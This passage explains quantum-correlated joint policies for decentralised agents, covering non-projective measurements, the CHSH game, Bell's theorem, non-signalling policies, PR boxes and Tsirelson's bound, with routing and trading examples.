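A counting argument in *Shared randomness and device-independent dimension witnessing* (2016) shows when this must happen. Let two agents have $m$ observations and $k$ actions each, and arrange the probabilities $\pi(a_1, a_2 \mid o_1, o_2)$ in a matrix whose rows are the pairs $(o_1, a_1)$ and whose columns are the pairs $(o_2, a_2)$. If each agent's system has dimension $d$, the rank of this matrix is at most $d^2$, because each entry is linear in $M_1$ and in $M_2$, which lie in real vector spaces of dimension $d^2$.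 But mixtures of deterministic policies can reach rank $m(k-1)+1$. With two actions and four observations, this rank is 5, whereas two qubits allow at most 4. Two qubits by themselves therefore cannot reproduce every shared-randomness policy here, even though they can carry out each deterministic policy in the mixture.

No amount of shared randomness reproduces everything that two qubits can do. But if the agents share no random numbers, some shared-randomness policies require quantum systems of arbitrarily large dimension as the number of observations or actions grows. Agents with small quantum systems may therefore want shared random numbers as well. These do not raise the best expected reward, but they can help if the team has to keep an average within a limit.

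### Measurements that are not projective

A two-dimensional space has room for only two orthogonal directions, so a projective measurement on a qubit has at most two possible outcomes. An agent with one qubit and three actions then has to leave one action out each time it measures. A general POVM avoids this limit. The standard example is the trine, whose three matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac23 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac16 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{6} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{6} & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac16 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{6} \\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{6} & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

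They sum to the identity, but they are not projections and no two of them are orthogonal.

Naimark's theorem says that an agent can carry out any POVM by means of a projective measurement on a larger system. For a POVM $M_1, \dots, M_m$, let the agent attach an auxiliary system of dimension $m$ in a fixed state. It then applies a reversible transformation to the two systems together, which acts on the original system as

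$$V = \sum_j \sqrt{M_j} \otimes |j\rangle.$$

Such a transformation exists because $V$ preserves lengths and angles, which follows from $V^\dagger V = \sum_j M_j = I$ (the dagger marks the conjugate transpose). Finally, the agent measures the auxiliary system in the standard basis and gets outcome $j$ with probability $\mathrm{tr}(\sqrt{M_j}\,\rho\,\sqrt{M_j}) = \mathrm{tr}(\rho M_j)$, as required.

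For the trine, one extra level is enough. Following a recipe in Vértesi and Bene's *A two-qubit Bell inequality for which POVM measurements are relevant* (2010), take the vectors

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac23},\, 0,\, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big), \qquad \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6},\, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big), \qquad \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6},\, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big).$$

These vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, so they define a projective measurement on a three-level system. On a state that uses only the first two levels, this measurement gives the same probabilities as the trine.

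The auxiliary system is local and starts in a fixed state, so adding it does not increase what the agents share. Projective measurements can therefore produce every entangled policy if the agents may use systems of any size, and Deshpande and Kulkarni define entangled policies using these measurements. Rout, Horodecki and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Robust Certification of Non-projective Qubit Measurements without Inputs*, note that an auxiliary system as large as the original one is enough if the agent may also choose among projective measurements at random and relabel their outcomes.

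For a fixed dimension, the choice between projective measurements and general POVMs can affect the reward, but only for agents with at least three actions. If an agent has two actions, as each router does, its POVM consists of $M_0$ and $I - M_0$, which have the same eigenvectors. The agent can reproduce the POVM's action probabilities by measuring projectively along these eigenvectors and then taking action 0 with probability equal to the corresponding eigenvalue of $M_0$. This private randomness cannot raise the best expected reward, so some projective measurement does at least as well as the POVM.

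The physicist Nicolas Gisin asked whether POVMs ever give a larger violation of a Bell inequality on a given state than projective measurements do. Vértesi and Bene found a case with three actions in which they do. Alice has three possible observations and Bob has two. Alice chooses among three actions after her third observation, and every other choice is between two. The score is $c$ times a version of the CHSH expression, which involves only Alice's first two observations, plus a smaller term for her third.

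If $c$ is large, Bob's measurements have to stay close to the ones that are best for CHSH. With these measurements and the Bell state held fixed, Alice's third measurement should maximise, up to a constant factor, the quantity

$$\mathrm{tr}(M_0 F_0) + \mathrm{tr}(M_1 F_1), \qquad F_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad F_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\sqrt2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1-\sqrt2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

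A projective measurement can use only two of the three actions and achieves a value of at most 1, while a POVM that uses all three achieves about 1.0714.

In the full task with $c = 100$, the best score on two qubits is 21.0680 with projective measurements and at least 21.0895 with POVMs, a gain of only about 0.1%. The limit for shared randomness is 1. Projective measurements on three-level systems can match the POVM score, as Naimark's theorem predicts. In *A higher quantum bound for the Vértesi-Bene-Bell-inequality*, Barra, Gómez and colleagues (2012) optimised all the measurements together and obtained slightly higher scores, but calculated that an experiment could tolerate an error of only 0.0018 in each part of the score, when 0.01 was typical for experiments with photons.

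*Device-independent certification of a nonprojective qubit measurement* (Gómez, Gómez and colleagues, 2016) introduced a different inequality that made an experiment possible. Its value is at most 1 with shared randomness and at most 1.2711 with two-outcome quantum measurements in any dimension, while unrestricted quantum measurements reach about 1.2990 with a trine on one side. The team measured $1.2824 \pm 0.0013$ with pairs of entangled photons. The detectors registered only about 15% of the photons, so the result assumes that the detected pairs were representative. The apparatus also illustrates Naimark's theorem, because the three-outcome measurement on a photon's polarisation used the photon's path through an interferometer as the auxiliary system.

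Rout and colleagues describe a task in which the effect is much larger, but only for agents without shared randomness. Two agents observe nothing, and each must pick one of three options so that their picks never match and all six unequal pairs are equally likely. They can do this by sharing the Bell state $(|01\rangle - |10\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and both measuring the trine. Projective measurements on two qubits cannot achieve this, even with private randomness and relabelling. The difference persists until noise makes up a quarter of the state. However, two agents with a shared list of random numbers could read their picks from the list, so this is not a quantum advantage over shared randomness.

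### Measurement outcomes as advice

So far, the outcome of the measurement has been the action itself. An agent could also treat the outcome as advice, which it weighs together with its history before it acts. Any joint policy has the form

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_x q(x \mid h) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid x_i, h_i),$$

where $x_i$ is agent $i$'s advice. With shared randomness, the distribution $q$ does not depend on $h$. With a shared quantum state, it has the form

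$$q(x \mid h) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\rho \bigotimes_i \widetilde M_i(x_i \mid h_i)\Big).$$

Gardiner and colleagues use this second form to train agents, because it separates a quantum "coordinator" that supplies the advice from ordinary local policies that act on it. (To produce the POVMs, they use a function called QuantumSoftmax, which turns arbitrary complex matrices into one.)

Their Proposition 5 states that the advice form and the original definition give exactly the same policies, even for a fixed state $\rho$. In one direction, the proof is immediate: let the advice be the action, and let each agent follow it. In the other direction, move each agent's local policy inside the trace, which is possible because the trace and the tensor product are linear:

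$$\pi(a \mid h) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\rho \bigotimes_i M_i(a_i \mid h_i)\Big), \qquad M_i(a_i \mid h_i) = \sum_{x_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid x_i, h_i)\, \widetilde M_i(x_i \mid h_i).$$

The new matrices are positive semidefinite because they are sums of positive semidefinite matrices with nonnegative weights. They add up to the identity because the probabilities $\pi_i(a_i \mid x_i, h_i)$ sum to 1 over the actions. They therefore form a POVM, which the agents could have measured directly. An agent gains no new policies by processing the outcome after the measurement, since it already knew its history when it chose the measurement.

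This equivalence requires enough different pieces of advice. By Proposition 6, for every number of outcomes $k$ and every dimension $d \ge 2$, some POVM with $k$ outcomes does not arise from any POVM with fewer outcomes, however the agent processes the result. (The paper also includes $d = 1$, where the claim fails for $k \ge 2$: a one-dimensional measurement is just a private random draw, and the agent can make that draw while it processes a single outcome.)

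If $k \le d$, the proof uses $k$ mutually orthogonal projections that sum to the identity. If one piece of advice could lead to two different actions, its matrix would have to lie within two orthogonal subspaces at once, so it would be zero. Each action therefore needs its own piece of advice.

If $k > d$, the proof uses matrices of rank one, no two of which are proportional. The trine is an example with $k = 3$ and $d = 2$, and in general one can take

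$$M(a) = \frac1k\, v_a v_a^\dagger, \qquad v_a = \big(1,\, \omega^{-a},\, \omega^{-2a},\, \dots,\, \omega^{-(d-1)a}\big)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \omega = e^{2\pi i/k}.$$

A sum of positive semidefinite matrices has rank one only if all its nonzero terms are proportional to one another. So every piece of advice that can lead to action $a$ must have a matrix proportional to $M(a)$. No matrix is proportional to two different $M(a)$, so there must again be at least $k$ pieces of advice.

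Proposition 6 concerns single measurements and leaves open whether the agents could produce the same joint policy from a different state with less advice. *Quantum correlations are stronger than all nonsignaling correlations produced by n-outcome measurements* (Kleinmann and Cabello, 2015) settles that question in general. It proves that, for every $n$, there are entangled policies that agents cannot produce if their measurements have at most $n$ outcomes each. This holds whatever state they share, even with unlimited shared randomness to choose among the measurements. In one task the paper analyses, with two observations and four actions per agent, shared randomness scores at most 0. With entanglement, the upper limit is 0.2071 if the measurements have two outcomes, 0.3050 if they have three and 0.3648 if there is no restriction.

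## The CHSH game, where entanglement beats shared randomness

In the CHSH game, a referee draws two bits $x$ and $y$ independently, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and gives $x$ to Alice and $y$ to Bob. Alice answers with a bit $a$ and Bob with a bit $b$. They win if

$$a \oplus b = x \wedge y.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ (XOR) means addition modulo 2, so the left side is 0 if the answers are equal and 1 if they differ. The right side (AND) is 1 only if both questions are 1. The players must therefore give different answers when both questions are 1 and equal answers in the other three cases. Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published the inequality behind the game in 1969 as a test of physical theories. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) treats it as a cooperative game.

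### The classical limit of three quarters

Suppose first that the players follow a fixed rule. Alice answers $a_0$ to question 0 and $a_1$ to question 1, and Bob answers $b_0$ or $b_1$. To win on every pair of questions, they would need

$$a_0 \oplus b_0 = 0, \qquad a_0 \oplus b_1 = 0, \qquad a_1 \oplus b_0 = 0, \qquad a_1 \oplus b_1 = 1.$$

Now add the four equations modulo 2. Each of the four bits appears twice on the left, so the left sides add up to 0 whatever the bits are. The right sides add up to 1. The four conditions therefore cannot all hold, and a fixed rule wins on at most three of the four pairs. The rule "always answer 0" fails only when both questions are 1, so the best win probability for a fixed rule is exactly $\tfrac34$. (The same sum shows that the number of failures is always odd, so every rule wins on either three pairs or one.)

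Shared randomness does not raise this limit, because it only lets the players choose at random among fixed rules, but it can spread their losses evenly across the question pairs. For each pair there is a rule that fails only on that pair, so players who together pick one of these four rules at random win 75% of the time on every pair.

The limit is the CHSH inequality in another form. If $E_{xy}$ is again the probability that the answers agree minus the probability that they differ, the players give equal answers with probability $(1+E_{xy})/2$ and different answers with probability $(1-E_{xy})/2$. Averaging over the four pairs gives the conversion in *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025):

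$$P(\text{win}) = \frac12 + \frac{S}{8}, \qquad S = E_{00} + E_{01} + E_{10} - E_{11}.$$

The inequality $S \le 2$ thus says that the players win at most three quarters of the time.

### The entangled strategy

Let Alice and Bob share the Bell state. Its density matrix has only four nonzero entries, all equal to $\tfrac12$, and the Born rule becomes

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho_{\text{Bell}}\,(M \otimes N)\big) = \tfrac12 \big(M_{11}N_{11} + M_{12}N_{12} + M_{21}N_{21} + M_{22}N_{22}\big).$$

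We find the probability of a pair of answers by multiplying the matching entries of the two players' matrices, adding the products and halving the sum.

In the strategy that Cleve and colleagues describe, Alice measures in the standard basis if her question is 0 and in the diagonal basis if it is 1. Her matrices for the answer 0 are

$$M(0 \mid x{=}0) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M(0 \mid x{=}1) = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

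Bob's measurements are tilted by an angle $\theta = \pi/8$, or 22.5°, to either side of the standard basis. His matrices for the answer 0 are

$$N(0 \mid y{=}0) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos^2\theta & \tfrac12\sin2\theta \\ \tfrac12\sin2\theta & \sin^2\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N(0 \mid y{=}1) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos^2\theta & -\tfrac12\sin2\theta \\ -\tfrac12\sin2\theta & \sin^2\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

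In each case, the matrix for answer 1 is the identity minus the matrix for answer 0. Numerically, $\cos^2\theta \approx 0.854$, $\sin^2\theta \approx 0.146$ and $\tfrac12\sin2\theta \approx 0.354$.

(Gardiner and colleagues give the same strategy but leave out the factor $\tfrac12$ in Bob's off-diagonal entries. The matrices they print are not a valid POVM, because each has a negative eigenvalue of about −0.29. On questions 1 and 0, they would make the players agree with a "probability" of about 1.21.)

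When both questions are 0, Alice's matrix for the answer 0 has a single 1 in the top left corner, so the probability that both answer 0 is half the top left entry of Bob's matrix for that answer, $\tfrac12\cos^2\theta$. Her matrix for the answer 1 has its single 1 in the bottom right corner, where Bob's has $1 - \sin^2\theta = \cos^2\theta$, so both answer 1 with probability $\tfrac12\cos^2\theta$ too. They therefore win with probability $\cos^2\theta$. When Alice's question is 0 and Bob's is 1, the result is the same, because Bob's matrices have the same diagonals as for question 0 and Alice's are zero off the diagonal.

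On questions 1 and 0, the off-diagonal entries matter. The probability that both players answer 0 is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\big(\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta + \sin2\theta\big) = \tfrac14\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big) = \tfrac12\cos^2\tfrac{\pi}{8}.$$

The last step uses the identity $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac12(1+\cos2\theta)$. When both answers are 1, both players' off-diagonal entries change sign, but the signs cancel in the products, so the probability is the same. On questions 1 and 1, only Bob's off-diagonal entries have the opposite sign. The players then give different answers, as the rules require, with probability $\cos^2\theta$, and equal answers with probability $\sin^2\theta$.

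| Questions $x, y$ | Both answer 0 | $a=0$, $b=1$ | $a=1$, $b=0$ | Both answer 1 | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.854 |
| 0, 1 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.854 |
| 1, 0 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.854 |
| 1, 1 | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.854 |

Players who share entanglement can win with probability $\cos^2(\pi/8) \approx 0.854$ on every pair of questions, which is the most that entanglement allows. Entanglement still helps if they receive the questions for $n$ separate games at once and must win all of them. *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026) proves that their chance without entanglement is at most about $0.809^n$, while with entanglement it is about $0.854^n$.

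The measurement angles show where the extra wins come from. Alice measures at 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, while Bob measures at 22.5° for question 0 and −22.5° for question 1. In order, the four angles are −22.5° (Bob), 0° (Alice), 22.5° (Bob) and 45° (Alice). The three pairs of questions that call for equal answers each use two neighbouring angles, and the pair that calls for different answers uses the first and last.

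With a fixed rule, the answers at the two ends can differ only if at least one pair of neighbours differs. Under shared randomness, the probability that the ends differ is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that neighbours differ. In the entangled strategy, each of the three pairs of neighbours differs with probability 0.146, which adds up to 0.439, but the ends differ with probability 0.854. The probability of different answers is the squared sine of the angle between the measurements, so tripling the angle from 22.5° to 67.5° makes it almost six times as large. In the shared-variable model from Bell's paper, this probability is proportional to the angle, so it would be $\tfrac14$ for neighbours and $\tfrac34$ for the ends, and the players would win exactly 75% of the time.

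The angles need not be exact. If the spacing between neighbours is $\delta$ instead of 22.5°, the formula for photon pairs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) gives $S = 3\cos2\delta - \cos6\delta$. $S$ exceeds 2 for every spacing between 0° and about 34°. Even at 10°, the players win 79% of the time.

### The premises of Bell's argument

The classical limit applies to much more than lists of random numbers. It covers anything that two players could carry away from a common source, including physical properties that nobody has discovered yet. Let $\lambda$ stand for all of it. The argument has three premises:

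1. No communication: for a given $\lambda$, Alice's answer does not depend on Bob's question, and Bob's does not depend on hers.
2. Independent questions: the distribution of $\lambda$ is the same for all pairs of questions, so $q(\lambda \mid x,y) = q(\lambda)$.
3. A common cause that is a random variable: $\lambda$ has some definite value in each round, and for a given value and given questions, the two answers are statistically independent.

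By the ordinary rules of probability, any joint policy with such a variable has the form

$$\pi(a,b \mid x,y) = \sum_\lambda q(\lambda \mid x,y)\; p(a \mid b,x,y,\lambda)\; p(b \mid x,y,\lambda).$$

The premise of independent questions replaces $q(\lambda \mid x,y)$ with $q(\lambda)$. The common-cause premise removes $b$ from Alice's factor. The premise of no communication then removes $y$ from her factor and $x$ from Bob's, which leaves

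$$\pi(a,b \mid x,y) = \sum_\lambda q(\lambda)\; p(a \mid x,\lambda)\; p(b \mid y,\lambda).$$

This is a shared-randomness policy, so it wins at most three quarters of the time. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) stresses that the argument does not assume determinism, since each answer may still be random once $\lambda$ is fixed.

If Alice can send Bob a single bit, they can win every time. She sends him her question and answers 0, and he answers $x \wedge y$. They can also win every time if $\lambda$ contains Alice's question. Shimony, Horne and Clauser illustrated this in 1976 with a conspiracy story, in which someone writes a list of questions and answers in advance, has the devices programmed with the answers and gets assistants to ask the listed questions. Such a list can reproduce any correlations. To make this explanation implausible, experimenters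 have chosen their measurements using light from distant quasars and input from about 100,000 volunteers.

In the standard quantum description of players who share a Bell state, the common cause is the state $\rho$ itself, and the premise that fails is that the answers are independent given this cause. The players prepare $\rho$ before the referee draws the questions, and it is the same in every round, so the questions are independent of it. Given $\rho$, each player answers 0 or 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ whatever the other's question is, so the premise of no communication holds too. But on questions 0 and 0, both players answer 0 with probability 0.427, whereas independent answers would give $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.25$. Gardiner and colleagues likewise conclude that $\rho$ contains all the shared causes of the two answers and that no random variable can take its place.

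The common-cause premise goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause and are independent given that cause. For example, if two people each carry a note of the same coin flip, the notes match, but they are independent given the result of the flip. *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (2016) proposes a quantum version of the principle, in which an entangled state can count as a common cause even though it does not make the outcomes independent.

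Other accounts of quantum mechanics give up a different premise, and the later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* classifies them by which one. The de Broglie–Bohm theory adds definite particle positions to $\lambda$, which fix every outcome, but it lets a measurement on one side influence a distant particle. Superdeterminism holds that the questions and $\lambda$ are correlated through their shared past. Many-worlds interpretations reject the argument's implicit assumption that each measurement has a single outcome. Bacciagaluppi, Hermens and Leegwater (2026), in *Extending Bell's Theorem*, argue that some violations of independence would make signalling possible in principle. By ruling out such signalling, they prove a version of Bell's theorem that does not need independence as a separate premise.

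This dispute makes little difference to a team, because all these accounts aim to reproduce the probabilities in the table. Agents who measure a Bell state will win about 85% of their games whichever account is right.

### Why no message travels faster than light

Entangled particles do not carry information about the questions between the players, and the table shows why. Gardiner and colleagues call the idea that they do a misconception. It would require the information to travel faster than light if the players were far apart. The idea is tempting because, without entanglement, players whose questions are independent of what they share can win more than 75% of the time only if such information passes between them.

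Like every entangled policy, this one is non-signalling. When Bob's question is 1, for example, he answers 0 with probability $0.427 + 0.073 = \tfrac12$ if Alice's question is 0 and with probability $0.073 + 0.427 = \tfrac12$ if it is 1, so he learns nothing about her questions from his answers, however many rounds they play. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner describe the correlations as instantaneous, which in practice means that neither router has to wait for a message before it acts.

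Bell's theorem does not rule out a hidden influence between the players' particles, since the de Broglie–Bohm theory contains one. The players cannot use this influence to signal as long as the particle positions have their usual random distribution, because nobody can then control the positions well enough to encode a message. *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (2012) proves that any classical causal model of these correlations must be fine-tuned, meaning that its parameters need special values for the hidden influence to stay undetectable in either player's own results. Del Santo and Gisin add that influences travelling at a finite speed, however much faster than light, cannot explain the correlations without also allowing signals.

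### The game as a team task

The simplified routing task from the beginning is the CHSH game with different names. A short job is question 0 and a long job is question 1, while the left-hand server is answer 0 and the right-hand server is answer 1. The rule "always go left" never splits a pair of long jobs. Routers that share a Bell state and measure at the angles for their own jobs split 85.4% of long pairs, but they also wrongly split 14.6% of the other pairs.

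Ding and Jiang (2024), in *Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy*, find the same structure in a simplified model of high-frequency trading. A firm has one server at the New York Stock Exchange and another at NASDAQ, about 56 km away, and the two trade stocks whose prices usually move together. Each server places a buy order and a sell order in sequence, and the first is more likely to be filled. To reduce risk, the servers should normally start with opposite orders, so that a likely purchase at one exchange offsets a likely sale at the other. But each server also checks for a sign that the stocks have begun to move in opposite directions, and if both detect it, they should start with the same kind of order. This is the CHSH game with "same" and "different" exchanged, and swapping the labels of one server's two actions gives the original game.

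In practice, the two observations are rarely equally likely. If each server sees the sign independently with probability $p$, Ding and Jiang prove that entanglement helps only when $p$ lies between $1 - 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.293$ and $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$. When the sign is rare, a team without entanglement can ignore it and be wrong only when both servers see it, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = \tfrac13$ this rule succeeds 88.9% of the time, more often than the measurements described above, which still succeed 85.4% of the time because they do equally well on every pair of observations. The servers have to choose new angles to regain the advantage. If the first measures at 0° without the sign and 20.7° with it, and the second at 6.8° and −13.9°, they succeed 89.3% of the time.

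## Non-signalling policies and the limit on what entanglement can do

Entanglement raises the maximum win probability in the CHSH game from 75% to about 85%. The ban on communication alone would allow the players to win every round, because there is a joint policy that does so without either player's answers revealing anything about the other's question. No quantum state can produce this policy. It belongs to the non-signalling class, which contains all joint policies that carry no message between agents.

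### The equations that define the class

A joint policy for two agents is non-signalling if summing over one agent's actions removes that agent's observation from the result:

$$\sum_{a_2} \pi(a_1, a_2 \mid o_1, o_2) = \sum_{a_2} \pi(a_1, a_2 \mid o_1, o'_2) \quad \text{for all } a_1, o_1, o_2, o'_2,$$

and likewise with the agents exchanged. For $n$ agents, Gardiner and colleagues require the same of every split of the team into two groups $I$ and $J$:

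$$\sum_{a_J} \pi(a_I, a_J \mid o_I, o_J) = \sum_{a_J} \pi(a_I, a_J \mid o_I, o'_J).$$

With three or more agents, it is not enough that each agent's own actions are independent of what the others observe. Suppose that the third agent observes a bit, and that the first two choose random bits that are equal if the observed bit is 0 and different if it is 1. Each of the two produces a fair coin flip, but anyone who sees both flips knows the third agent's observation. (The condition that Deshpande and Kulkarni print restricts only single agents, so it would admit this policy. For their two-agent problems it is sufficient.)

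Barrett, Linden and colleagues point out in *Non-local correlations as an information theoretic resource* that a shorter list of conditions is enough. For each agent, the joint distribution of all the other agents' actions must not depend on that agent's observation. The condition for a whole group $J$ follows because we can change its members' observations one at a time, and no single change alters the joint distribution of actions for the agents in $I$.

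The non-signalling conditions are linear equations. Together with the requirements that probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1, they define a bounded set using finitely many linear constraints, so the non-signalling policies form a polytope. For two agents with two observations and two actions each, a joint policy consists of 16 probabilities. Normalisation reduces the dimension to 12, and the non-signalling equations reduce it to 8. The shared-randomness polytope lies inside this one and also has dimension 8. The non-signalling polytope has 16 facets and 24 corners, and the shared-randomness polytope has 24 facets and 16 corners.

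### The Popescu-Rohrlich box

Sixteen of the 24 corners are the deterministic policies. The other eight are all versions of a single policy, with observations or actions relabelled:

$$\pi(a, b \mid x, y) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 & \text{if } a \oplus b = x \wedge y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the Popescu-Rohrlich box, or PR box. It gives positive probability only to winning answers, so it wins the CHSH game every time and has $S = 4$. It is also non-signalling. For any pair of questions, each of Alice's answers occurs with exactly one of Bob's, and each such combination has probability $\tfrac12$. Alice therefore answers 0 half the time whatever Bob's question is, and the same holds for Bob whatever Alice's question is.

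No other non-signalling policy wins every time. Let $p$ be the probability that Alice answers 0 to question 0. When she has question 0, her answer must equal Bob's whichever question he has, so he answers 0 with probability $p$ to both of his questions. When Alice has question 1 and Bob has question 0, their answers must also be equal, so Alice answers 0 to question 1 with probability $p$. But when both have question 1, their answers must differ, so that probability must also be $1 - p$. Hence $p = \tfrac12$, and players who always win without signalling must each answer 0 or 1 with equal probability.

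### Tsirelson's bound

Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that entangled players cannot exceed $S = 2\sqrt2$. The proof below follows a later argument by Lawrence Landau, which *Bell nonlocality* summarises.

By Naimark's theorem, it is enough to consider projective measurements. For each question, take the matrix for answer 0 minus the matrix for answer 1, and call the result $A_x$ for Alice and $B_y$ for Bob. These matrices have eigenvalues $\pm1$, so their squares are the identity, and $E_{xy} = \mathrm{tr}(\rho\, A_x \otimes B_y)$. The CHSH expression is then $S = \mathrm{tr}(\rho\, C)$, with

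$$C = A_0 \otimes (B_0 + B_1) + A_1 \otimes (B_0 - B_1).$$

When we multiply $C$ by itself, most terms cancel or reduce to the identity, which leaves

$$C^2 = 4I - (A_0A_1 - A_1A_0) \otimes (B_0B_1 - B_1B_0).$$

(The review prints the last term with the opposite sign, which does not affect the bound.) Multiplying a vector by any $A_x$ or $B_y$ leaves its length unchanged, so each bracket can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 2, and the two together by at most 4. The eigenvalues of $C^2$ are therefore at most 8, and those of $C$ at most $2\sqrt2$. Since $S$ is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of $C$,

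$$S \le 2\sqrt2, \qquad P(\text{win}) = \frac12 + \frac S8 \le \frac12 + \frac{\sqrt2}{4} \approx 0.854.$$

The strategy with measurements 22.5° apart reaches this bound. For $S$ to exceed 2, the limit for shared randomness, each player needs two measurements whose matrices do not commute. If $A_0A_1 = A_1A_0$, the last term in the formula for $C^2$ vanishes and $S$ is at most 2.

### The full chain of classes

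The best win probabilities of 0.75, 0.854 and 1 separate shared-randomness, entangled and non-signalling policies. They cannot separate non-signalling policies from unrestricted ones, since no policy wins more than every time. A different task does so. If the second agent must name a random bit that only the first has observed, every non-signalling policy succeeds half the time, whereas a policy that copies the first agent's observation always succeeds. Gardiner and colleagues state the whole chain as a proposition:

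$$\text{factorised} \subsetneq \text{shared-randomness} \subsetneq \text{entangled} \subsetneq \text{non-signalling} \subsetneq \text{unrestricted}.$$

| Step | Policy that only the larger class contains | Smallest two-agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised to shared-randomness | Both agents act on the same coin flip | One observation and two actions each |
| Shared-randomness to entangled | The best entangled CHSH strategy | Two observations and two actions each |
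| Entangled to non-signalling | The PR box | Two observations and two actions each |
| Non-signalling to unrestricted | The second agent copies the first agent's observation | Two observations for the first agent, two actions for the second |

The middle two steps need at least two possible observations for each agent. If Bob has only one, a non-signalling policy gives his action the same distribution whatever Alice observes. The agents can therefore use shared randomness to draw his action in advance, and Alice can draw hers from its conditional distribution given his action and her observation. Every non-signalling policy is then a shared-randomness policy.

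### Policies that send no message but need one

Anantharam and Borkar refuted the conjecture that shared randomness can produce every non-signalling policy. Their counterexample, which Dhingra and Kulkarni reproduce, has two agents with two observations and three actions each. The first agent always picks 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the second agent's action follows from this table:

| Observations (first, second) | If the first plays 0 | If the first plays 1 | If the first plays 2 |
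|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row contains every action once, so the second agent's actions are also uniformly random in all four cases, and the policy is non-signalling. If it were a mixture of deterministic policies, each one would have to obey all four rows. Suppose one of them has the first agent play 0 on observation 0. Then the second agent plays 2 on observation 0, by the first row. The first agent must therefore play 2 on observation 1, by the third row, and the second agent must play 2 on observation 1, by the fourth. But then the first agent must play 1 on observation 0, by the second row, which contradicts the assumption that it plays 0. Starting from 1 or 2 fails in the same way.

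This policy is a PR box with three outcomes, by a theorem of Barrett and colleagues. After relabelling, the two agents' actions are equal unless both agents observe 1, in which case the second action is one higher, modulo 3. Entanglement cannot produce this policy either, because agents who had it could exceed Tsirelson's bound in the CHSH game. Each agent would answer 1 if its action was 1, and 0 otherwise. They would win every time on three of the four pairs of questions and two thirds of the time on the fourth, for an average of $\tfrac{11}{12}$, or about 92%.

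Agents can carry out non-signalling policies if they can communicate. In a protocol from Barrett and colleagues, Alice and Bob produce the ordinary PR box with one shared random bit $r$ and one message. Alice answers $r$ and sends Bob her question $x$, and he answers $r \oplus (x \wedge y)$. Although Alice sends a message in every round, Bob's answer reveals nothing about $x$ to anyone who does not know $r$. The non-signalling condition restricts only the policy's probabilities, so a policy can satisfy it even if the agents need to communicate to produce those probabilities. Dhingra and Kulkarni conclude that the condition is too weak to define what a decentralised team may do.

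Their own counterexample needs only two actions. It uses the PR box a third of the time and one of two deterministic policies otherwise. They show that agents can produce it with shared randomness and a one-way message. This does not rule out producing it with entanglement alone, because messages can also imitate the best entangled CHSH strategy, which needs no communication. Tsirelson's bound does not rule this out either, because the policy's $S$ is only $\tfrac83 \approx 2.67$, which is within the bound.

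A stricter test does. Gachechiladze and Miklin (2026), in *Information Causality Characterizes the Set of Quantum Correlations*, describe the Tsirelson-Landau-Masanes criterion, which every entangled policy with two observations and two actions per agent satisfies:

$$\big|\arcsin D_{00} + \arcsin D_{01} + \arcsin D_{10} - \arcsin D_{11}\big| \le \pi.$$

Here $D_{xy}$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two agents' actions when they observe $x$ and $y$. For Dhingra and Kulkarni's policy, the coefficients are about 0.447, 1, 0.447 and −1. The angles add up to about 233°, which exceeds the limit of 180°, so entanglement cannot produce this policy either.

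### Attempts to explain the bound

Tsirelson's proof derives the limit from the mathematics of quantum theory. Physicists have also looked for a simpler principle that would rule out the PR box and all other correlations that entanglement cannot produce. One candidate concerns communication complexity, the number of bits two people must exchange to compute a function of data they hold separately. Wim van Dam showed that PR boxes would make this number trivially small.

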